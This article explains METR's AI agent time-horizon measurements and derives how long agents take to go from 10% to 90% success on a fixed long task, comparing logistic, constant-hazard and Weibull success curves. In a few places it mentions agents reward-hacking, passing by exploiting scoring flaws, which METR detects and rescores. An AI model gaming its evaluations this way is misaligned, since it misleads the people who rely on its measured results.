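# How long an AI agent takes to go from 10 to 90 percent success on a fixed long task

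## What is measured: success rates, task length and time horizons

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a command line and a code editor, that let it carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Agents finish short tasks more often than long ones, and the length of the tasks that the best agents can finish has grown exponentially for several years. These two patterns make it possible to estimate how quickly agents go from rarely finishing a particular long task to nearly always finishing it.

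In one example task, an agent must make a Python program that tests trades against past market data run thirty times as fast by writing custom CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. All existing functions must still work. A skilled programmer needs about eight hours to do this. Suppose the best agents available in some month succeed in one attempt out of ten. How many months pass before the best agents then available succeed in nine out of ten?

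*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists this task as one of five examples of the work it set for agents. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's data are the main evidence for how long an agent takes to go from 10 to 90 percent success on the task.

### Terms

A run is one independent attempt by an agent at a task, scored as success or failure, and the success rate is the share of runs that succeed. Human time, or task length, is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task, and is used as a measure of difficulty. The agent's own working time is a separate quantity. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new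 results.

A long task also has to be a single connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that someone can understand only if they remember the earlier ones.

Percentages are awkward for arithmetic because they can't go below 0 or above 100, so statisticians often convert a success rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of −2.197. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and +2.197 at 90%.

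A success curve gives one agent's success rate as a function of human time. METR uses a logistic curve, on which the log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. In the notation of Kwa and colleagues, the chance of success is

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With logarithms to base 2, β is the slope: the number of units of log-odds that the agent loses each time the task length doubles. The base matters when comparing published figures, because a slope fitted with natural logarithms has to be multiplied by 0.693 to give the slope per doubling.

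An imaginary agent has an h of two hours and a slope of 0.6, a value chosen only to make the example easy to follow.

| Human time | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | +1.2 | 77% |
| 1 hour | +0.6 | 65% |
| 2 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −1.8 | 14% |
| 32 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

Each doubling of task length lowers the agent's log-odds of success by 0.6, but the drop in success rate shrinks from 15 percentage points between one and two hours to 6 between sixteen and thirty-two hours. A larger slope would make the success rate fall more steeply as tasks get longer.

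The time horizon is the time a human needs for a task at which an agent's success curve crosses a stated rate. The imaginary agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. "Time horizon" without a rate refers to the 50% horizon. According to a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, a four-hour horizon means that an agent can replace four consecutive hours of one person's work with a 50% success rate, not that it can work alone for four hours.

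The doubling time, D, is the number of months it takes the time horizon of the best available agents to double. The 10–90 interval is the calendar time between the first agents that succeed on a task in 10% of runs and the first that succeed in 90%. As horizons grow, the success rate on a task of fixed length rises along the success curve, so the curve's slope and the doubling time together determine the interval.

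### How METR gets from runs to a trend

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours. Kwa and colleagues wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a software developer's work that take between one and 30 seconds. They wrote these because the language models of 2019 and 2020 could do nothing longer. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Another, which takes nearly an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples.

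METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. They had about five years of experience on average and generally worked with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The study drew on more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as six hours long. This average suits a curve fitted to the logarithm of length, because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the times. METR had no human timing for 21 HCAST tasks and used its own estimates.

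The human times are less certain than a single figure per task suggests. On HCAST and RE-Bench, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the average excludes the failures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so this uncertainty affects estimates of how fast horizons grow less than estimates of which agent first reaches eight hours.

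METR's task lengths are based on the times of people who were new to each task, as a new employee or a freelancer would be. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An "eight-hour task" in these data therefore takes a capable newcomer eight hours, while someone who knows the code might finish it in a morning.

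To test a model, METR combines it with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes messages between them. It tries the combination on a small development set of tasks, then runs it independently on each task in the test set, about eight times in the 2025 study and six in later practice. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended work, and they rescore runs where they find it.

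METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks naturally have one of these two outcomes, but others produce a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. For those, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human participants were also trying to reach; on RE-Bench, it is the average score from human attempts of seven to nine hours. A run that falls just short of the threshold counts the same as one that produced nothing, so an agent can improve a good deal on such a task before its success rate changes.

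METR next fits one logistic curve to all of an agent's results to estimate h and β. Some tasks come in families of close variants, and tasks from larger families get less weight in the fit so that these families do not dominate it. The resulting pooled curve describes success across many different tasks and need not match the curve for any one of them.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests the assumption of a straight line in log-odds by fitting a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but outside that range it was close to linear in the logarithm of human time. The straight line therefore fits poorly at lengths well below eight hours, which affects the horizons of earlier agents more than the part of the scale relevant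 to long tasks.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date its developer first announced the model, and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025. A developer may have had the same ability in-house for some time before the announcement, so an interval read off this line is an interval between public models.

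### Three versions of the task suite

METR has changed the tasks twice since the first study. In January 2026 it released version 1.1, which by its own count has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the original. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed and timed only five of those 31. The other long tasks are placed on the horizontal axis of the success curve using experts' estimates of their length.

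The revision raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

By February 2026, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already passed most of it. From May, the results page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A replacement came on November 20, 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review,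 describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some require judgement, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. The METR researchers who scored these evaluations considered none of them useful.

A success rate means something different when people, rather than a program, score the task. A program that checks whether code runs thirty times faster will return the same result next year, but a panel of researchers may judge the same work differently. A rise in the pass rate from 10% to 90% under human scoring could therefore partly reflect a change in the scorers' standards.

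### What a fixed task requires

A task is fixed only if its conditions, including its instructions, stay the same, because clearer instructions can turn a failure into a success even if the agent hasn't improved. By this strict standard, the 40 tasks whose definitions METR revised for version 1.1 became new tasks, and results from before and after the revision should not be plotted on the same curve.

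The tools have to be the same too. When METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to a widely used alternative called Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks under both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On the enlarged suite, the two horizons were nearly equal, at 116 and 119 minutes, so METR attributes only a small part of the difference between its two versions to the software. A small shift can still matter for a single task near a threshold. METR's published trend doesn't keep the tools the same, as the definition requires, because its staff choose a suitable scaffold for each model. Some of the growth in horizons may therefore come from better scaffolds.

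The scoring must also stay fixed, including the threshold for a pass and the treatment of reward hacks, and so must the number of attempts. An agent that succeeds in 10% of single runs will succeed at least once in ten independent runs about 65% of the time, and anyone able to recognise the successful run could report the higher figure. Here a success rate always refers to one run, within a set limit on time and tokens.

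The 10% and 90% thresholds are conventions, and nothing special happens to an agent at either one. They are equally far from 50% in log-odds, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and they correspond roughly to "occasionally works" and "usually works". The choice of thresholds affects the size of the answer, since the span from 10% to 90% is 4.39 units of log-odds, against 2.77 from 20% to 80% and 5.89 from 5% to 95%. The upper threshold is harder to measure. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80%, and Kwa and colleagues did not think their data could support confident estimates at very high rates such as 95%. Because 90% lies between 80% and 95%, the estimate there depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than the estimate at the midpoint does.

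## The basic calculation: months between 10 and 90 percent

Together, the success curve and the growth trend in horizons give the best agents' chance of success on one task at any given date.

### Derivation

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of h and a task of length t. On a logistic curve with a slope of β per doubling, the agent's log-odds of success are

log-odds = β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Suppose the best agents now have a horizon of h₀, and that this horizon doubles every D months. After m months it has doubled m/D times, and each doubling adds 1 to its base-2 logarithm:

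log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + m/D

Putting this into the first equation gives

log-odds = β · (log₂ h₀ − log₂ t) + (β/D) · m

For a fixed task, the first term is a constant. The second grows by β/D every month, so the log-odds rise in a straight line over time. Between 10% and 90% success, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1. That is an 81-fold increase, or ln 81 = 4.39 units of log-odds. At β/D units a month, the rise takes

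10–90 interval = ln 81 ÷ (β/D) = 4.39 · D/β

The task length t appears only in the constant term, so it cancels out of the interval. A longer task reaches 10% and 90% later by the same number of months, so its length affects when the transition happens but not how long it takes. For example, a task four times as long as another (two doublings) passes every threshold 2D months after the shorter one.

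This cancellation depends on β staying the same as agents improve. If newer agents had steeper or flatter curves than older ones, the interval would differ between short and long tasks. METR's published horizons use a separate slope for each agent, but a later METR post on modelling choices compared that method with others, including a single slope shared by all agents. The shared slope was the best at predicting an agent's results on each family of tasks from its results on the others. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own cross-validation, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The original study also supports a constant slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, as they would if the curve moved along the length axis without changing shape.

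### A worked case

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the tasks of the 2025 study. Going from 10 to 90 percent raises the log-odds of success by 4.39, which takes 4.39/0.6 = 7.3 doublings of the time horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, the recent figure from Kinniment and colleagues, that is about 26 months. The logistic curve is symmetric in log-odds, so 13 of those months come before the 50 percent point and 13 after it.

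Applied to the eight-hour CUDA task, the calculation runs as follows.

| Months from the 50% point | Horizon of the best agents | Success rate on the task |
|---|---|---|
| −13.2 | 38 minutes | 10% |
| −7.2 | 2 hours | 23% |
| −3.6 | 4 hours | 35% |
| 0 | 8 hours | 50% |
| +3.6 | 16 hours | 65% |
| +7.2 | 32 hours | 77% |
| +13.2 | 101 hours | 90% |

Agents reach 10 percent success when their horizon is about a thirteenth of the task's length and 90 percent when it is about thirteen times the task's length, a 160-fold increase. A 32-hour task would go from 10 to 90 percent in the same way 7.2 months later, starting when the horizon is two and a half hours.

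The success rate rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, even though the agents' horizon grows at a constant rate. Going from 10% to 20% takes 4.9 months, as long as going from 40% to 60%, because both multiply the odds of success by 2.25.

The next table gives the interval in months for other slopes and doubling times. The doubling times of 7 and 4.3 months come from the January 2026 update by METR (2026) and are based on the trends for models since 2019 and since 2023, respectively.

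| Slope per doubling | Doublings needed | D = 7 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.0 | 77 | 47 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 51 | 31 | 26 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 15 | 9 | 8 |

The interval is proportional to the doubling time D and inversely proportional to the slope β, so halving D has the same effect as doubling β. The slope matters more in the table because it varies by a factor of five, while the doubling time varies by a factor of two. The table includes slopes steeper than 0.6 because that value describes average success across many tasks, and success on a single task may rise faster than the average.

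### A shortcut from published horizons

METR usually publishes a 50% and an 80% horizon for a model without its slope. The two horizons are enough to recover it. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4 = 1.386. The agent gains that much when the task shrinks from its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon, which is log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon) halvings. Therefore

β = 1.386 ÷ log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

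and, since the number of doublings needed is 4.39/β,

doublings needed = 3.17 · log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

On the original task suite, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The ratio of the two is 5.5, and its base-2 logarithm is 2.45, so the transition takes 7.8 doublings. The slope is therefore 0.57, and at 3.6 months per doubling the transition takes 28 months. This is close to the worked case, as expected, because Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to 6.3 to 8.2 doublings.

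The result varies considerably from model to model. On version 1.1 of the suite, GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons became 3 hours 34 minutes and 32 minutes, which puts 8.7 doublings between 10 and 90 percent success. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had horizons of about 12 hours and 70 minutes, or 10.7 doublings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a month later, had horizons of 5 hours 50 minutes and 90 minutes, or 6.2 doublings. The transition on a fixed task probably did not become 40% shorter within a month.

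Part of the spread comes from a few failures on very short tasks, which flatten the whole fitted curve. When the METR post on modelling choices changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The shortcut then gives about 7 doublings instead of 10.7.

Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters, so they aren't separate measurements. METR warns that better performance on tasks near the 20% horizon can therefore lower the 80% horizon. The shortcut recovers the slope of the fitted curve but can't test whether the curve is right. Averaging the ratio over several models is safer than using the ratio for the newest one.

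### Units of the slope

Papers report slopes in three units, depending on whether they take the logarithm of task length in base 2, e or 10. The same curve has a different slope in each unit, because a factor of ten contains 3.32 doublings and a factor of e (2.718) contains 1.44.

| Unit of the published slope | Multiply by this to get β per doubling | The worked case (0.6) in this unit |
|---|---|---|
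| Per doubling (log₂) | 1 | 0.60 |
| Per natural-log unit (ln) | 0.693 | 0.87 |
| Per factor of ten (log₁₀) | 0.301 | 1.99 |

Using the wrong unit for the slope changes the answer a great deal. The right answer is 26 months, but putting 0.87 into the formula as if it were a slope per doubling gives 18 months, and doing the same with 1.99 gives 8.

The mistake is easy to make because some sources write "log" without a base. METR's post on modelling choices does so, and then gives the horizon at any success rate p as

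p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

which holds only if β is a slope per natural-log unit. With a β of 0.6, the formula puts the 80% horizon at a tenth of the 50% horizon. Converting to 0.87 first makes it a fifth, in agreement with the four-to-sixfold gap in the data. So the published average of 0.6 must be a slope per doubling. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* confirms this in passing, since it equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds for each doubling of task length, and e^0.25 is 1.28.

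In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks. They found that the log-odds of acceptable work fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, or 0.08 per doubling. They also refitted the data of Kwa and colleagues for comparison and found a drop of 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling.

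The second figure is about half of METR's 0.6, and a difference in units doesn't explain the gap. Mertens and colleagues mention the refit only as an unreported check, so the reason is uncertain, but their main equation fits one curve to all models, and the refit may do the same. A single curve for weak and strong agents is flatter than the curve for any one of them, because the weak agents fail many short tasks and the strong ones pass many long ones. The formula for the interval needs the slope for a single agent, so 0.6 is the better figure.

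### Other thresholds

The time between any two success rates is D/β times the difference between their log-odds. In the worked case, D/β is 3.6/0.6, so each unit of log-odds takes six months.

| From | To | Increase in the odds | Units of log-odds | Months (β = 0.6, D = 3.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 16-fold | 2.77 | 17 |
| 50% | 90% | 9-fold | 2.20 | 13 |
| 10% | 90% | 81-fold | 4.39 | 26 |
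| 90% | 99% | 11-fold | 2.40 | 14 |

Going from 90% to 99% success takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90%, though it adds only nine percentage points. If a task requires 99% success, the wait after an agent reaches 90% is therefore a little more than half as long as the 10–90 interval.

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, applied the same reasoning to a single agent at one point in time. Moving from 50% to 80% reliability multiplies the odds of success by four and, on Ho's reading of METR's curve, divides the task length by four. Moving from 50% to 99% divides it by roughly 100, so an agent with a one-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. Ho's rule assumes that the odds fall by the same factor as the task length grows, which means the log-odds fall by 0.69 per doubling of task length. With a slope of 0.6 instead, the 99% horizon is about 200 times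 shorter than the 50% horizon.

The last row of the table is the least certain. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%, but has not measured this. Other curves can match the logistic around 50% and still give a very different time from 90% to 99%.

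### The monthly gain in log-odds

The formula depends on the slope β and the doubling time D only through their ratio, β/D, which is the log-odds that the best agents gain on a fixed task each month. In the worked case, this ratio is 0.6/3.6 = 0.167, which adds about four percentage points a month when the success rate is near 50%.

Comparing fields by doubling time alone can be misleading. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the task length at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months for office tasks, faster than the 3.6 months for software. But the slope for office tasks is 0.08 per doubling, so the monthly gain is only 0.030, less than a fifth of the software figure. Going from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes 146 months, about 12 years, compared with 26 months for software.

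The success rates themselves support the slower figure. In the same data, the best models went from 60% to 70% on 1.5-hour tasks between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That is a log-odds gain of 0.44 in about 15 months, or 0.03 a month.

When the success curve is nearly flat, a small rise in success rates moves the horizon a long way, so the horizon can double quickly while success rates hardly change. Mertens and colleagues make this point about their own estimate, so they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. On their figures, going from 10% to 90% on an office task would take 54 doublings of the horizon. That many doublings would turn one minute into some 34 billion years, so the horizon has little meaning as a length of work in that setting. METR's study of different domains excludes from its main analysis any benchmark on which most models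 have a slope below 0.25.

The ratio β/D is also less sensitive than β or D alone to how people measure task length. Suppose one set of time estimates exaggerates the differences between tasks, so that every true doubling of length counts as two. The measured slope β and the measured doubling time D are then both half their true values, so β/D stays the same.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days on it, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suggest that its time estimates may be too low, particularly for the easier issues. If so, part of the apparent difference in speed comes from a stretched time scale, and that part would not shorten the interval on a fixed issue.

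A wrong guess at the slope has a similar effect. For the many benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and worked out the horizon from the score. When it tried this method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems for which it also had detailed results, the horizon appeared to grow faster than it did, because the true slope was much steeper than 0.6. A curve that is too flat turns each rise in score into too large an increase in task length. The errors in β and D partly cancel in the ratio when the doubling time is used with the slope assumed in deriving it. Combining that doubling time with a steeper slope from another source would make the interval too short.

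Both quantities can also be estimated together. Mertens and colleagues include the model's release date in their equation, so its coefficient is the gain in log-odds over time. Nguyen and Fithian plot the fitted success rate at fixed task lengths against release date, which directly shows the rise on tasks of one length. Without a slope, a doubling time can't be converted into an interval. For example, METR estimates that Tesla's self-driving software doubles its horizon about every 20 months but has no slope for it, so we can't calculate how long the software would take to go from completing a given drive 10 percent of the time to 90 percent.

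## Choosing the shape of the success curve

The estimate of 26 months assumes a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6. Other curves fit METR's data about as well, and some of them follow from a simple model of how an agent fails at a long task.

### Tasks as chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent must get all of them right, and it gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The agent then finishes the task with probability qⁿ. If n is 100, a 10% success rate requires q = 0.1^(1/100), or 97.72%, which is an error rate of 2.28% per step. A 90% success rate requires an error rate of 0.105% per step, about 22 times lower.

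| Steps in the task | Error per step at 10% success | Error per step at 90% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.6% | 1.05% | 19.6 |
| 100 | 2.28% | 0.105% | 21.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.230% | 0.0105% | 21.8 |

The ratio of the error rate at 10 percent success to the error rate at 90 percent hardly depends on the number of steps, n. When errors are rare, the error rate that gives a success rate p is close to −ln(p)/n, so n cancels and the ratio approaches ln 0.1/ln 0.9 ≈ 21.85.

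Success on a long task rises very steeply with step accuracy, q. With 1,000 steps, it goes from 10% to 90% as q goes from 99.77% to 99.99%. An agent with a small error rate e has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/e steps, so its horizon doubles when its error rate halves. If horizons grow exponentially, the error rate therefore halves at regular intervals. Going from 10% to 90% success requires a 21.85-fold fall in the error rate, or 4.45 halvings, whether the task has a hundred steps or ten thousand. If q instead rose by a fixed amount each month, agents would go from 10% to 90% almost at once.

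The steps don't have to be equally hard. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) also breaks long tasks into sequential steps, but adds up their surprisals. The surprisal of a success is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a step that the agent nearly always gets right adds almost nothing and a hard one adds a lot. The agent's chance of finishing is e^(−total), so going from 10% to 90% means reducing the total from 2.303 to 0.105. If better agents have smaller surprisals by the same factor on every step, this still takes 4.45 halvings.

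Here, an error means a mistake the agent doesn't recover from. If the agent breaks a program but then notices and repairs it, that doesn't count as an error. So the error rate falls when the agent checks its work better, as well as when it makes fewer mistakes.

### Constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the steps with continuous time. The hazard is the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake in the next stretch of a task, given that it has made none so far. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that this chance is the same for every minute of human time, from the start of the task to the end. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and an agent's 50% horizon h is its half-life:

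p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Describing an hour's work as six ten-minute subtasks instead of one task doesn't change the agent's chance of success, which depends only on how long the work would take a human in total.

An agent succeeds 10% of the time on a task of log₂ 10 = 3.32 half-lives, and 90% of the time on a task of log₂(10/9) = 0.152 half-lives. To go from 10% to 90% on a fixed task, its horizon has to grow by the ratio of these, 21.85, which is again 4.45 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 16 months, ten fewer than the logistic estimate. On the eight-hour CUDA task, the best agents reach 10% when their horizon is 2.4 hours and 90% when it is 53 hours.

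Going from 10% to 50% success takes 1.7 doublings (6 months), while going from 50% to 90% takes 2.7 (10 months). An agent's hazard over the whole task adds up to 2.3 expected fatal mistakes at 10% success, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.105 at 90%. Expected mistakes must therefore fall 3.3-fold to get from 10% to 50%, and 6.6-fold to get from 50% to 90%.

Ord argued for the constant hazard mostly because it is simple. Its curve has one parameter, while the logistic has two, and by eye it fitted the six agents plotted in the 2025 METR study about as well, though better for some than for others. It also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

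The constant-hazard model fitted human results less well. People in the METR study succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gave the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4% and the discrepancy is much larger than the essay states. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may mix people of different ability.

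### Hazards that fall as the task goes on

The Weibull curve, a standard tool in studies of survival and equipment failure, lets the hazard change over the course of a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter κ is 1, rises as the task goes on when κ is above 1, and falls when κ is below 1. With κ at 0.6, for example, an agent's hazard per minute eight hours into a task is 44% of what it was after one hour.

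For success to rise from 10% to 90%, (t/h)^κ must shrink by a factor of 21.85, so the horizon h must double 4.45/κ times. The next table shows how many months that takes at a doubling time of D = 3.6 months, with the logistic curve for comparison.

| Curve | 10% to 50% | 50% to 90% | 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, κ = 1 (constant hazard) | 6.2 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.9 | 17.8 |
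| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 10.4 | 16.3 | 26.7 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.37 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 43.3 |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 26.4 |

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the resulting estimates of κ as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With the models' values, going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 18 to 27 months.

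The published horizons give a similar range for κ. On a Weibull curve, the 50% horizon is 3.11^(1/κ) times the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of four to six, which corresponds to a κ between 0.63 and 0.82. A constant hazard (κ = 1) would give a ratio of only about three.

These fits led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a February 2026 post. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it extends, so Ord was persuaded not by the better fit alone but by κ being significantly below 1 for every model. However, Zhao proves that a pooled curve cannot show how the hazard changes within any one task, so a falling curve does not establish a falling hazard.

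Ord also observed that the values of κ clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved over the years, while the hazard shrank by the same factor at every point in a task. This observation matters more for the interval because it means the curve moved toward longer tasks and kept its shape, as the interval formulas require.

Estimates of κ for individual models are unreliable, though. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was only average. Instead, its fitted κ was similar to that of other models, and the only explanation Ord could offer was the small amount of data for each model.

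### Why the logistic and Weibull intervals agree

In the table, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 and a logistic curve with β = 0.6 give almost the same total. At the 50% point of a Weibull curve, the log-odds of success fall by 0.96κ per doubling of task length, so κ and β are nearly equal when the two curves are equally steep there. Most of the difference between Ord's 16 months and the logistic estimate of 26 therefore comes from steepness. A logistic curve with β = 0.96 would also give about 16 months.

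*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first essay, offers a rationale for the logistic by treating an attempt at a task as a contest between agent and task. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess Elo ratings, each side has a score, and its chance of winning is its own score divided by the sum of the two. If the agent's score is its horizon h and the task's score is its length t, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t). This is a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69 per doubling of the horizon, so going from 10 to 90 percent success takes 6.3 doublings, or 23 months. Raising both scores to the same power can give any other slope.

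In the chain account, an agent fails because a task has many steps and it can slip at any of them. In the contest account, it fails because the task as a whole is too hard for it, and longer tasks tend to be harder. Length and difficulty rise together on METR's tasks, so a success curve can't separate the two explanations. Ord reports that the logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull, but still slightly prefers the Weibull, which Ord considers more plausible before looking at the data.

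### METR's comparison of curves

METR made a broader comparison in March 2026. Besides its usual logistic curve, it tried

- a logistic curve with one slope for all agents
- a logistic curve capped at 99.5% success, with and without an allowance for correlation between runs of the same task
- a Weibull curve
- a Cauchy curve, which levels off much more slowly at both ends
- logistic and Cauchy curves fitted by least squares
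- four methods that assume no formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length

The cap reflects research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, was the most sensitive to the choice of curve. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. At 3.6 months per doubling, those factors equal about 2 and 4 months of progress. The choice of tasks matters far more for the 50% horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 50% horizon, a range equal to 13 months of progress.

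The 10–90 interval depends on the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the alternative curves mostly narrowed that gap by lowering the 50% horizon and raising the 80% one. METR's figures are enough to calculate the interval that four of the fits imply for Opus 4.6.

| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 10–90 interval at D = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, its own slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 38 months |
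| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 36 months |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 32 months |
| Logistic, slope shared by all agents | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 27 months |

The shared slope is about 0.58 per doubling, close to the 0.6 used so far, while Opus 4.6's own slope is about 0.41. Switching between these two logistic fits changes the interval by 11 months, more than switching from Opus 4.6's own logistic curve to a Weibull does.

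METR then tested how well each fit predicted an agent's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. It left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so alike that the result on one would reveal the result on another. The shared-slope fit predicted best by both squared error and likelihood, the probability that a curve assigns to the actual results. The Weibull, most of the other logistic fits and one of the formula-free methods did nearly as well.

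METR attributes the shared slope's better predictions to noise in the individual slopes. Each agent has only about 230 tasks, so a few odd results can distort its curve. Failures on very short tasks flatten it most, because in a likelihood fit one failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as much as one where it predicts 50%. Pooling the slopes averages out this noise. METR first pulled each agent's slope partway toward the average and found that predictions kept improving the harder it pulled. Using the same slope for every agent is the limit of that process.

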